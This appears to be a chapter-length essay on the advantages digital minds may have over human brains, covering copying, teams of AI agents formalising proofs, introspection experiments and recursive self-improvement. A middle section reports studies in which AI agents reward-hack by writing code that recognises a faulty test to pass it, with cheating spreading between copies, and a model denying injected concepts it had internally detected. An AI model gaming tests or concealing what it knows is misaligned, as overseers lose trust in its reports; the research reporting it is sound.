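The speed of signals limits how large a brain can be and still work as a single unit. If a signal has to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds, it has 5 milliseconds each way. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so the brain can be at most 0.6 metres across. A sphere that wide has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres, which is the limit Bostrom gives. His limit for an electronic system is 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. A sphere of that volume is roughly 1,050 kilometres across, and a signal can cross it in 5 milliseconds at 70% of the speed of light, about the speed of signals in optical fibre.

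The limit of 110 litres assumes the fastest nerve fibres, and many fibres are much slower. At 30 metres a second, the same calculation gives a limit of 15 centimetres across, or about 1.8 litres, which is not much larger than the human brain's volume of about 1.3 litres.

A machine cannot have the full advantages of size and speed at once. Light travels only 15 centimetres during one cycle of a 2 GHz processor, so a machine whose parts must all exchange signals every cycle has to be about as small as a brain. In a machine the size of a dwarf planet, each processor would go through 20 million cycles while a signal made one round trip. Most of the machine's thinking would have to happen locally, and it might resemble a society more than a single fast mind.

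People cannot add neurons to their brains, but the owner of a computer can buy another. Yudkowsky noted that human ancestors took about five million years to gain a sixfold increase in the capacity of the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, relative to other primates. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years. However, a larger computer helps only a mind whose design can use it. Yudkowsky granted that intelligence is "more software than hardware", and the sperm whale is not more intelligent than us even though its brain is five times the size of ours.

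Machines can also have much more memory. According to Bostrom, people can hold only four or five items in working memory, and a mind with room for more might grasp all at once relationships that people have to work through piece by piece. He also cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits in the long term, or 125 megabytes, far less than a cheap smartphone. Both comparisons are loose. An item in working memory can be a whole idea, such as a chess opening, and nobody knows how many bits of computer memory would do the same job.

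People also act on information slowly. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper about connecting brains to computers, explains a survey by Zheng and Meister that found people work at about 10 bits a second across very different tasks. The figure measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. For example, a fast typist enters about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Pressing a key harder doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

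The brain as a whole therefore processes far more than ten bits a second, since just seeing the keyboard takes more than that. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* adds that the estimates come from people using natural bodies and fixed interfaces, so they don't establish what a person could do with a different connection to the world. They still show how slowly people now communicate their conclusions, which matters a great deal when many people have to work together.

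The brain has the advantage in energy use. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 97 watts, and the brain uses about a fifth of that, or roughly 20 watts. A single Nvidia H100, a chip that many companies have used to train and run AI models, can draw 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. But the chip doesn't necessarily use more energy per task, because it can serve many users at once and may finish sooner. If it does in 100 seconds what takes a person an hour, it uses about the same energy as that person's brain.

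The brain's advantage in energy efficiency is clearer in learning. A brain running at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. One H100 at full power uses that much in seven months, and developers train leading models on many thousands of such chips. However, developers can make any number of copies of a model after training it once, whereas each person has to learn everything separately.

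### Copying a mind and pooling what it learns

A digital mind can be copied as soon as there is a computer to run it on, and the copy begins with everything the original knew. A human takes nine months to be born and another two or three decades to become a trained worker. Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising a child through the first 18 years in the United States. Shulman and Bostrom note that an owner can also delete an old digital mind and immediately run a full-fledged new one on the same hardware.

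Any software is easy to copy, but how many copies of a mind could run at once is uncertain because it depends on how much computing power each one needs. Sotala estimated that a mind able to take over computers as well as the best criminals of 2012 could run about 12,000 copies of itself. He assumed that the mind controlled 350,000 personal computers, each a hundred times faster than those of 2012, and that each copy needed 10^13 operations a second. If each copy needed 10^18, the low end of the range he quotes for simulating a brain, the same computers could run only about an eighth of a copy.

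Copying a mind adds more minds without making any of them more capable. Yudkowsky remarked that six humans have a fair advantage over one, but that one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. If a problem requires an idea that a mind could never have, a thousand copies working separately won't have it either. But copies can help a lot if the mind has even a small chance of finding the idea. If that chance is one in a thousand per attempt and the attempts are independent, at least one of a thousand copies will find it about 63% of the time.

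Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that digital minds can also share what they learn far better than people can. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that set the strength of its connections. Suppose N identical networks each study a different batch of examples. Network i works out g_i, the gradient, which gives the direction in which its error rises fastest as the weights change. All the networks then make the same change to their weights w:

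w_new = w − η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) / N,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average error. So if the batches are equally large, every network ends up exactly as if it had studied all N batches itself.

Brains cannot share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same connections and one brain's strengths are of no use in another. People have to put what they know into words. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each is small by current standards, yet sending those weights through language at ten bits a second would take about fifty years. Much of that information may be redundant, but language would still be far slower than copying the weights directly.

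The method requires the networks to begin each step with the same weights. Bostrom similarly warned that minds can swap memories directly only if they store them in the same format. Developers use the method routinely in training, but they usually release a model with fixed weights, so what one copy works out after release doesn't reach the others unless it goes into a shared record. Most systems in use today fall far short of the billion copies Bostrom imagined, which synchronise every hour so that each knows what any of them has learned.

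A shared record can still be very useful. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of 16 million lines of code, based on a 7,500-page reference work on geometry. People and AI agents can import the library's theorems directly into new proofs. The users don't need to resemble one another or trust a theorem's author, because a computer has checked the proof.

### Common goals

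Large groups of people often fail to obtain things that all their members want. Sotala attributes this to free riding, following the economist Mancur Olson. Each member has a reason to leave the work to others when everyone benefits whether or not they helped. Suppose a member of a group of 1,000 can spend $1 to produce benefits worth $5, shared equally. The contributor gets back only half a cent, so if all the members are selfish, nobody contributes, even though each contribution would leave the group $4 better off.

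A group of digital minds could avoid this problem if every member cared only about the total. Each would then see a gain of 4 and contribute, without needing contracts, supervisors or police. Bostrom calls a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan".

This advantage depends on a common goal, though, and copying alone does not supply one. If the original wants the bridge repaired, all its copies will too, but if it wants to be rich, each copy will want wealth for itself, and they may compete with one another as people do. Sotala allows that copies of a human mind might co-operate no better than humans do now, unless they came to accept their own deletion as long as other copies survived.

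Even group members who agree completely have to decide who does what and avoid duplicating work, which is easier if they exchange information quickly. Yudkowsky expected advanced AIs to share thoughts and memories directly, and a single AI to run several lines of thought at once to represent different points of view. He therefore doubted that the distinction between a group and an individual applies to minds in general, though a team whose members can only leave notes for one another is still clearly a group.

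### What teams of copies did in 2026

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in a 129-page paper in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude took 11 days to formalise the proof in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. Claude wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

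The agents were translating known mathematics. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been leading a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by Buzzard, notes that the agents followed an account of Wiles's argument from 1995, not the more modern proof he was working on. Even so, the theorem was the last unsolved item on a twenty-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges.

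*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a researcher directed a team of dozens of agents, which used a platform called Prove2Me. The platform kept a graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements that would together imply it. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and any other could look up which parts were ready to prove. Each proof had its own file, so the agents did not interfere with one another's work.

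Anthropic later repeated the project with 1,000 agents, a newer model and no researcher directing the work. One agent led and 999 helped, and they coordinated through an ordinary database. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the first team, with a third as much output and a proof one seventh as long. They also started with 59 intermediate milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Because of this head start and the newer model, the speedup doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents. If the first team had fifty members, the second was twenty times as large, and a ninefold speedup looks modest for a team that also had those two advantages.

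The company Axiom Math took on a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians had published the proof in more than 500 articles totaling some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, put the number of papers and books involved at 715.

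The pace surprised people in the field. Han notes that 15 people took six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important part of the classification. FormaTheoria formalised that theorem and three others between January and August 2026. At the start of September, Zhou Yuan, one of its developers, said that formalising the complete classification was still very far off. Axiom announced a complete formalisation less than eight weeks later.

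Formalising proofs suits teams of copies unusually well. A long proof divides into thousands of small statements, and Lean can check each one regardless of who wrote it. A team designing a school curriculum could also divide up the work, but it would have no program to check which parts were right.

### Whether the traits of programs carry over

Today's models confirm Yudkowsky's warning that a real AI need not inherit the strengths of ordinary programs. Those strengths include immunity to boredom and the ability to carry out long tasks without slips caused by distraction or an overfull short-term memory.

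Memory is the clearest case. A database returns exactly what someone put into it, but a language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and during a long project it has to drop or shorten older material. Martin reports that Claude's early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. FormaTheoria's longest run lasted nine days, and keeping track of one large proof took hundreds of rounds of compression. Both projects coped by keeping a map of the proof outside the model. The model can then use a perfect memory much as a person uses a well-organised filing cabinet, though it can search the files much faster.

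The finished proofs contain no logical slips because Lean, an ordinary program of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, rejects any proof with a gap. Lean is also better than people at catching such gaps. In formalising the classification, Axiom found many small errors in the published mathematics, such as misprints and missing conditions, and 34 more noteworthy problems. A model working with Lean can therefore be more exact than human mathematicians. When the same model runs a business or writes a report, it has no such help and may not notice its mistakes.

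In the 1,000-agent project, the designers didn't assume that the lead agent would keep working, as they could have with a calculator. The software running the team sent it 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to continue. The agent might have continued without them.

The speed of the chips doesn't carry over directly to the agents either. The first team wrote about 6 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the second wrote about 2 billion. That averages about 19 tokens a second for each of the 1,000 agents over 28.7 hours. People speak two or three words a second. The average includes time the agents spent waiting for Lean or for one another, so they could write faster, but their speed advantage over people is still far less than ten million times.

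Consistency is perhaps the trait of ordinary programs that has carried over least to AI. Most programs do the same thing every time they get the same input. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the problem. Reward hacking meant breaking this rule to pass, for example with code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

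When agents running the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Small changes in the setting had large effects. Thirty of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone and their instructions included a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they worked in teams without that sentence. The rule against cheating was the same in both groups. Although copies of a model have identical weights, one copy's good behavior doesn't guarantee that another will behave well in a slightly different situation.

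### Errors that copies share

People in a group can often correct each other's mistakes because they make different ones. If ten reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion, but if they are ten copies of one reviewer with the same blind spot, the chance is still 10%.

Real cases lie between these extremes, and statistics has a simple formula for them. Suppose n judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

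n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. For 1,000 copies with a correlation of 0.3, a figure chosen only as an illustration, the result is about 3.3. Adding more copies can never raise it above 1/ρ. So a large team of copies may get through an enormous amount of work and still be little better than a small committee at judging whether the work is sound.

Lean protected the mathematical teams against shared errors because it does not have the models' blind spots. But it checks only whether a proof follows from its definitions. If every copy misread a passage in the same way, Lean would not detect that the definitions differed from what the original authors meant. The FormaTheoria team listed faithfulness to the original texts among its main difficulties, and the system stops and refers doubtful cases to people.

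Errors can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in many of which the agents could see their teammates' earlier work. In one experiment, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Among agents running GPT-4.1, 9% cheated when the record held no cheat and 86% when it held a single accepted one. For GPT-5.6 Terra the shares were 17% and 58%.

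Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. Vaid had another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna review the submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always with a rejection beside it, cheated as well. The model was much better at recognising a cheat as a reviewer than at resisting one as a worker. This is mildly encouraging for people who want copies to check one another, since copies that share a weakness in one role may not have it in another.

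Vaid considers two explanations, and both could be true. The agents may treat acceptance as permission, which fits the strong effect of the label. Or they may be learning a method, since every honest solution failed the faulty test and the cheat was an example of code that passed. That would explain why agents also copied cheats that were recorded as rejected. The spread of cheating is not unique to machines, since people also break rules more readily when they see others do so.

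In the largest experiment, Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Cheating among the rest rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating was 12% after three rounds. All 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule on the next problem. In another experiment, though, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not.

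These results come from one kind of programming task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mixing models might therefore stop a fault from spreading through a whole team, but the team would lose some of the advantages of identical copies, such as pooling weights. It would also be hard to predict which model to add. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

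## Advantages that require a mind to be understood and changed

Sotala concluded in 2012 that the advantages of digital minds depend mainly on how fast hardware improves and how easily anyone can modify a mind. Better hardware lets digital minds run faster and in more copies. If researchers take a long time to work out the software, computers may by then be far more powerful than the first digital minds need, which Sotala calls a hardware overhang. But removing a bias or adding an ability takes more than hardware. Whoever makes the change, whether the builder or the mind itself, has to understand the mind well enough to know which changes make sense.

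The owner of a neural network can read and overwrite every one of its billions of weights without understanding how it works or knowing which weights to change. Sotala expected a purpose-built AI to be easier to modify than an emulated human brain, because its builders could make it easy to understand and it could read its own design documents. Today's language models are closer to the emulated brain in this respect, because their developers wrote the training procedure, but training set the weights, and no document explains them.

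People can still use trial and error to change a mind they don't understand. Sotala describes making thousands or millions of copies, altering each one differently, testing them for a long time and deleting those that don't improve. This method depends on accurate tests. Suppose one alteration in 10,000 is a real improvement, and the test wrongly passes 1% of the others. A million copies would then yield 100 real improvements and about 10,000 false ones. A second, independent test with the same error rate would cut the false ones to about 100, but harmful effects that neither test measures would go undetected.

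### A sense for program code

Yudkowsky proposed giving an AI a sense for perceiving program code, much as sight lets people take in a scene at a glance. People have no such sense, so they have to reason their way through a program. He compared the programmer to a blind painter who produces a picture one pixel at a time, and he thought programs break so easily because people write them this way.

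A sense interprets data as well as delivering it. Sotala gives the example of colour. A blue object reflects different light under a yellow lamp than under a red one, yet people see it as blue both times because the visual system picks out what stays the same. A sense for code would pick out what different programs have in common. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. One program finds a term by calling itself to find the two previous terms, while another runs a loop that remembers only the last two numbers. The programs look different but give the same answers, and an AI with this sense would see that immediately.

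A good programmer would also want to see how the two programs differ. The simplest recursive program makes about 331 million calls to find term 40, while the loop takes about forty steps.

The proposal depends on someone working out what such a sense should detect. The sense could never be perfect, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output, but an imperfect one could still be extremely useful. Yudkowsky thought an AI with this sense might beat people at programming before it matched them in general intelligence.

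Current models partly fit that expectation. The teams of agents that formalised famous proofs wrote millions of lines of code, while agents still do badly at many ordinary office jobs. But nobody gave these models a separate sense for code. They take in both programs and prose as tokens, and they learned both from examples. Training may have produced something that works like the sense Yudkowsky imagined, but well-written code doesn't prove this, since humans can write good code without such a sense. A better test would be whether a model still recognises two programs as equivalent after one has been disguised.

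### Mixing deliberate and automatic thought

People do some of their thinking deliberately and the rest automatically, and they need practice to make a deliberate skill automatic. Yudkowsky suggested that other minds could mix the two much more freely. A mind on a computer might run simple, uncreative reasoning through a stripped-down process at very high speed. It might also think deliberately about matters that the human brain handles automatically, such as which features define a category. It might write a program and make it part of its own thinking, as if Kasparov could write search routines that fed into his intuitive view of a chessboard.

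For this to work, the mind must be able to move processing power between its parts, and each part must produce results the others can use. It must also know when the fast process is good enough. A routine that works for ordinary invoices could badly mishandle an unusual one if nothing prompts the mind to slow down.

Current systems have a limited version of this ability. A language model can write and run a program, but the output comes back as more text for it to interpret. The program is a tool the model consults, much as Kasparov might consult a chess computer, rather than part of the model's intuition. Making the skill automatic takes further training, which the developers control.

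### Inspecting one's own thinking

People can observe their thoughts but not the neurons that produce them. Yudkowsky points out that you can remember a birthday party but not your hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, recording it. A mind that could observe such processes might learn which of its habits work. In his example, an AI notices when it uses a rule of thumb, learns to predict the results, and gives the rule more computing power when it helps.

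A program can keep the necessary records by logging every step it takes, but the log is useful only to a mind that can interpret it. A mind's claim that it can interpret the log is poor evidence that it can. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce convincing descriptions of this kind without examining themselves.

Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, got around this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by altering a model's internal state and checking whether its reports changed to match. Lindsey recorded the model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted the activations for a comparison text to get a pattern that represented "all caps". Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added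 the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best network layer and injection strength. In the all-caps case, the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it can't have worked out the answer from its own words.

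Lindsey counts a model's report of its own state as introspection only if the report is accurate, depends on that state and doesn't merely follow from the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the state to itself as a thought before reporting it. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because that is now the most likely next word. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought, which requires an extra step. The evidence that the models represent their states to themselves in this way is still only indirect.

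*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises a strong objection to yes-or-no questions of this kind: an injection may disturb the whole network in a way that makes it more likely to say yes. Trials without an injection can't rule this out because they don't disturb the network. A better control is to inject a concept and then ask an unrelated question whose correct answer is no. A tendency to say yes would not by itself lead the model to name the injected concept, but the injection also makes the model more likely to mention that concept. Together, the two effects could produce some correct answers without introspection.

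In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with Qwen-32B, an open model. At first the model reported only 0.3% of the injections. When they also gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6%. With the document, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, compared with 0.61 bits without it. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. General confusion in the network would not produce such information, but the model was still far from identifying the concepts reliably.

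By default, the model denied detecting the injections, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs in its intermediate layers that it had detected them. These signs faded in the final layers. A model may therefore have information about its own state that it doesn't report.

This ability depends partly on training. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered as the assistant its developers had trained it to be. They concluded that introspection comes largely from post-training, the stage that follows learning from a huge body of text. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model, with 7 billion weights, that was trained directly to report injected concepts. It correctly reported "volcano", a concept that was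 never injected during training.

Lindsey also tested whether models use this kind of information when nobody asks them to introspect. When Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as a model's answer, the model later disowned it as an accident, but it accepted the word as its own if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that answer. Models also had some control over their internal states. A model told to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence represented aquariums more strongly than one told not to, though both represented them more than usual.

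To improve itself, a mind would need to do much more than notice a planted concept one time in five. It would need to find the process that caused a mistake, and Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations. But a mind may not need good introspection to study itself. A model could examine a copy of itself with the tools that researchers use, and in the Qwen experiment those tools showed that the model had detected planted concepts even when it denied detecting them.

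### Removing biases and unwanted drives

Some human traits helped our ancestors reproduce but now conflict with what people want. Yudkowsky suggests that if we could edit our own source code, we would make ourselves enjoy the treadmill and feel less bored doing our taxes. An emulated person might avoid fatigue without any editing. Sotala cites a proposal by Carl Shulman to copy a rested, motivated worker, then replace each tired copy with a fresh one. The fresh copy would lack anything the tired one had learned while working, so the method would suit routine work better than research.

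A mind that could change itself might also try to correct its faulty reasoning. Sotala explains that when people try to predict how much a company will grow in five years, they tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. If it has grown by 30% a year, people using this shortcut would predict that it will be 3.7 times as large, even if it has already sold its product to nearly everyone who wants one. A mind that could edit its shortcuts might add a check for reasons growth could slow. Sotala adds that people may have evolved to hold beliefs that help them socially, such as too much confidence in their own success, which makes it easier to win allies.

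A bias may be hard to remove without losing something useful. Many mental shortcuts make the best use of limited computing power. A mind with more power could do without some of them, but it would take on harder problems and need shortcuts for those. Boredom may be useful too, because it can stop people from persisting with fruitless work. These cases raise the evolutionary optimality challenge again, and a designer should answer it before removing a drive.

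A mind that edits its own motives could also damage its goals. Sotala describes wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. For example, an emulated person distressed by the deaths of friends might make themselves believe the friends are still alive, and would then see no reason to undo the change. A mind could first test a change on copies of itself, or try to prove that the change leaves its goals intact. A proof requires an exact statement of those goals, which nobody can yet give for a human mind.

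Sotala thought a purpose-built AI might never have human biases. Language models are a poor example of such an AI because they learn from human writing. They can also acquire faults from training that rewards passing tests. Copies of a model can share such faults, as the agents that copied their teammates' cheats show. Developers can retrain a model far more easily than anyone can retrain a person, but this may affect more than they intend. In Lindsey's experiments, some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and versions trained not to refuse requests did better at them.

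### Adding specialised modules

A mental module is a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information. Sotala lists proposed human modules for recognising faces, understanding language and detecting cheats, among others. A module may specialise in the form of information instead of its subject. For example, the rule that derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B" applies to any subject, but only to statements in that form. A specialised module can outperform a general method because it exploits regularities in its own kind of problem that other problems lack.

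Better algorithms can improve performance enormously. Sotala cites a production planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000, so algorithms alone doubled performance roughly every year. This benchmark may be unusually favourable, and human experts made the improvements, but the methods of 1988 clearly left a lot of room for better ones.

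For an added module to work, the rest of the mind also has to recognise which problems to send to it and understand the results. If that works, one mind could learn a skill and give the module to all the others. Developers can't easily transfer a language model's skills this way, because training spreads each skill across weights that other skills also use. Instead, they often connect the model to a separate program, such as the proof assistant Lean. This gives the model some of the benefits of a module, provided it can put the problem into a form the program accepts.

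Sotala notes that improving a module for creating new modules would have a disproportionate effect, since it would help with all the others.

### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, a mind's improvements to itself make it better at making further improvements. In 2002, Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, a fixed improver adds to a growing store. In human culture, for example, knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains that acquire it have stayed essentially the same. In strong self-improvement, the improver itself gets better.

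Strong self-improvement is not necessarily faster than weak self-improvement. Culture has grown exponentially with the same brains, while an AI that improves one small part of itself may become slightly better and then be unable to improve anything else. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all the work in the early stages, and he warned that recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

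He asked whether each round of improvements reveals enough new ones to make the next round possible. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to m more. If m is 0.5, the expected total, including the first improvement, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which is 2. If m is 0.9, the total is 10. If m is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit.

The time between improvements matters too. Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the first nuclear reactor. In December 1942, each neutron in Enrico Fermi's reactor led to an average of 1.0006 more, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that were released after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had been enough to reach an average of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that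 needs a new chip factory for each round of improvement would progress far more slowly than one that only needs to rewrite its software, even if each round helped equally.

A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback:

dI/dt = kI^r.

Here I is the mind's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the initial pace, and r sets how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, a mind that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. Each doubling of intelligence takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so successive doublings take more time when r is below 1, the same time when r is 1, and less time when r is above 1.

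The table starts with I = 1 and k = 0.1 a year, so all three minds initially improve at the same rate.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.4 | No finite value |

With r above 1 and I starting at 1, the formula reaches infinity after 1/((r − 1)k) years, which is 20 years in the last column. No real mind could do this, because something the equation leaves out, such as the energy supply or the time an experiment takes, would limit the pace long before then. The early rows also show how hard it would be to tell the cases apart in time. After ten years, the value of I for r = 1.5 is less than twice the value for r = 0.5.

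The value of r also depends on how one measures intelligence. If I grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same progress has r = 1 when measured by I and r = 0 when measured by its logarithm. Anyone who predicts an explosion therefore has to specify which measure will grow explosively. The number of research problems a mind can solve in a month would be a more useful measure than a score on an arbitrary scale.

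Yudkowsky quotes Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", the condition that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself and always takes the same time, growth is exponential and r is 1. If more intelligent designers also finish sooner, r is above 1.

### Diminishing returns and the lack of a compact theory

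The philosopher David Thorstad objects that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so they need more and more effort to keep up the same rate of progress. A more intelligent AI would be better at research, but it would also face harder problems.

To put both effects into the equation, suppose a mind's research ability grows as I^a and the effort needed for the next improvement grows as I^b. Then r = a − b. If b is 0.5, each doubling of intelligence makes the next improvement about 1.4 times as hard. If each doubling also doubles research ability, a is 1 and r is 0.5, so growth slows. If it quadruples research ability, a is 2 and r is 1.5, so growth accelerates. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out an explosion, but a mind must gain research ability fast enough to overcome them.

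Yudkowsky describes a stronger version of the objection. In many computing problems, each equal step in performance takes several times as much computing power as the last, so w units of work bring a gain of only log(w). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 6.908. Adding that gain to the original work and trying again raises the gain only to 6.915. Further rounds add almost nothing, so self-improvement would soon stall.

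Yudkowsky's counterargument is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He himself calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It is evidence against the idea that every step towards human intelligence was exponentially harder than the last. But it is weak evidence about the steps beyond human intelligence, or about how hard they would be for engineers.

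He also argues that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, so an AI that could do so should improve faster than human civilisation has. This is a good reason not to treat the history of economic growth as an upper limit. Still, people have reinvested their gains in education, instruments and more researchers, and Thorstad objects that discoveries get harder anyway. Nobody has measured a or b for minds more intelligent than ours, so neither side knows r.

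Another objection is that intelligence may have no core that a short theory like relativity could express. Sotala asks whether it is instead a collection of separate tricks, in which case no single insight would improve all of it. He also cites Richard Loosemore's argument that it may be impossible to derive a mind's overall behaviour from the rules its parts follow. If so, a designer could understand every part and still not know how a change would affect the whole.

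Sotala replies that a mind could still improve by systematically exploring related designs. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence was a complicated system of specialised parts, so his case for self-improvement never depended on a compact theory. A mind with many parts can be improved in many places, but if the parts depend on one another, a better way of storing memories might disrupt every process that uses those memories. The lack of a theory is a good reason to expect self-improvement to require many slow and expensive experiments, but not to think it impossible.

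### AI doing AI research

AI companies now use "recursive self-improvement" for something broader than a mind rewriting itself. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* defines it as the automation of AI research by AI agents. A model helps its developers build the next model, which then helps them more. This is a form of strong self-improvement because the model gets better each time, but the improver also includes people and computers.

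OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate on four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

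These rates have risen very fast, but their effect on research as a whole is smaller than one might expect. If all research consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and successful agents took up none of the researchers' time, people would finish about 1.9 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.46)). In practice, someone has to assign the tasks, check the results and deal with the failures. However, the calculation also leaves out experiments that agents can run but researchers would never have had time for. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI still regards humans as central to AI development.

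It is also hard to tell how much of the progress comes from the agents. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's earlier data showed a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but available computing power had grown too. OpenAI's success charts at that time also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. This is direct evidence for one link in the loop, since a better model helped people speed up model training.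 But the task had a clear measure of success, and comparing two models can't show whether the gains will grow or shrink with later ones.

Agents have done much worse when they had to come up with the idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a new training method. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and had to propose ideas, program them, run experiments and analyse the results.

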